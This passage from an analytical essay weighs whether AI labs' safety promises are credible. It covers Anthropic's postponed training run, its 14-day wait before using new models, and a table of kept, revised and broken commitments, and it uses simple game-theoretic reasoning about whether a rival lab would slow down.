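Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and had postponed the run to meet it. The company hadn't promised anyone that it would do this. The delay shows that Anthropic will wait when it can choose how long. A pact would let somebody else decide that, and might keep the company waiting long after it felt ready.

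In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would take other steps to pace development only if the whole industry did. He also thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. His reading is a little hard to reconcile with the delay, which Anthropic disclosed in the same document and undertook without waiting for other developers. One explanation is that a company's lawyers use a prospectus to list what could go wrong, so a promise to make sacrifices would be out of place. In a later post, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

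Amodei explains why a lab would make such sacrifices alone with an idea he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure. If this works, the lone pacer's 7 points in the table don't fully describe the position of a lab that slows down first, because its example also changes what its rivals want.

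Altman's offer to match the embedded evaluators fits this account. But a practice spreads easily when it attracts talented people and requires little sacrifice. A long slowdown might require a large sacrifice and drive talented people away, since many researchers want to work on the best models. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A better test would be whether a rival now postpones one of its own training runs for similar reasons.

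#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic now promises to wait 14 days before using a new model in capability research if the model "advances the frontier". Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, so Anthropic has left itself free to end it.

The two-week wait is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. If Anthropic trained three such models in four months, it would spend six weeks waiting, but its researchers could keep using the previous model and would lose only the new one's improvements over it. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and therefore require the wait. The wait will become a serious test if a new model is far better at AI research than the one before, because two weeks without it would then be a real sacrifice.

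#### Promises to stop altogether

Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. On the same day, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to commit to the same, according to techtrenches.dev. Each company would have to conclude that its own work could not be done safely, against the interests of its shareholders and probably of most of its staff. Outsiders could hardly prove that a lab had privately concluded this and carried on.

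### What a rival can infer

Sorted by what happened to them, the main promises look like this.

| Promise | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: assist a careful rival that is close to AGI | Never triggered, as far as anyone outside knows |
| OpenAI, 2023: give 20% of its computing power to a safety team | Broken, according to Fortune's sources |
| Anthropic, 2023: use ASL-3 safeguards when a model needs them | Kept in May 2025 |
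| Anthropic, 2023: define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 | Revised before it fell due, with little publicity |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Revised openly before any pause |
| Anthropic, June 2026: slow down if other developers verifiably do | Never triggered |
| Anthropic, September 2026: admit embedded evaluators | Kept, at a modest cost |
| Six companies, September 2026: the accord's auditing and controls | First deadlines at the end of December |
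| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days before using new models | Too recent to judge |

When rival labs each promise to slow down if the others do, a lab could pull ahead by breaking its promise after the others have slowed. No lab has yet been in that position, so there is no recorded case of one keeping or breaking such a promise.

The record also makes labs look more reliable than they are, because a company can revise a promise before it becomes costly to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs make 20 promises that will become costly. They revise 12 in advance, keep six and break two. The labs then have kept 75% of the eight promises that came due, but only 30% of the original 20. A rival who plans to rely on a promise for several years needs the lower figure.

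Labs also prefer to make promises they expect to find bearable. They publicise their own sacrifices, and almost everything known about the losses from the Mythos delay and the six-week delay comes from Amodei. A lab that kept a ruinous promise might have fallen too far behind to be counted as a frontier lab now.

Other biases make labs look less reliable than they are. A lab that drops a risky experiment because of its own policy may never mention it, while journalists and campaigners look hard for broken promises. Revising a promise isn't always bad faith, either. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy before anyone knew much about the models it would apply to, and some of its rules may have been poor. But a dropped promise is useless to a rival even if the lab had a good reason to drop it.

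The six-week delay should reassure a rival less if an unreliable lab would probably have done the same. In the riskier table, where the labs are in an assurance game, B should slow down if it is at least 55% confident that A will. Suppose B starts at 40%. It thinks a lab that would keep a pact has a 60% chance of making a delay like Anthropic's, and a lab that wouldn't has a 40% chance, because both kinds want to keep thieves out. Seeing the delay then raises B's confidence to 50%, which isn't enough. If B instead thinks an unreliable lab has only a 20% chance of making the delay, its confidence rises to 67% and it slows down.

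The alignment part of the delay is therefore stronger evidence than the security part, but outsiders know the least about it. In the original table, no record of kept promises would persuade B to slow down, because B gains by racing even against a lab it fully trusts.
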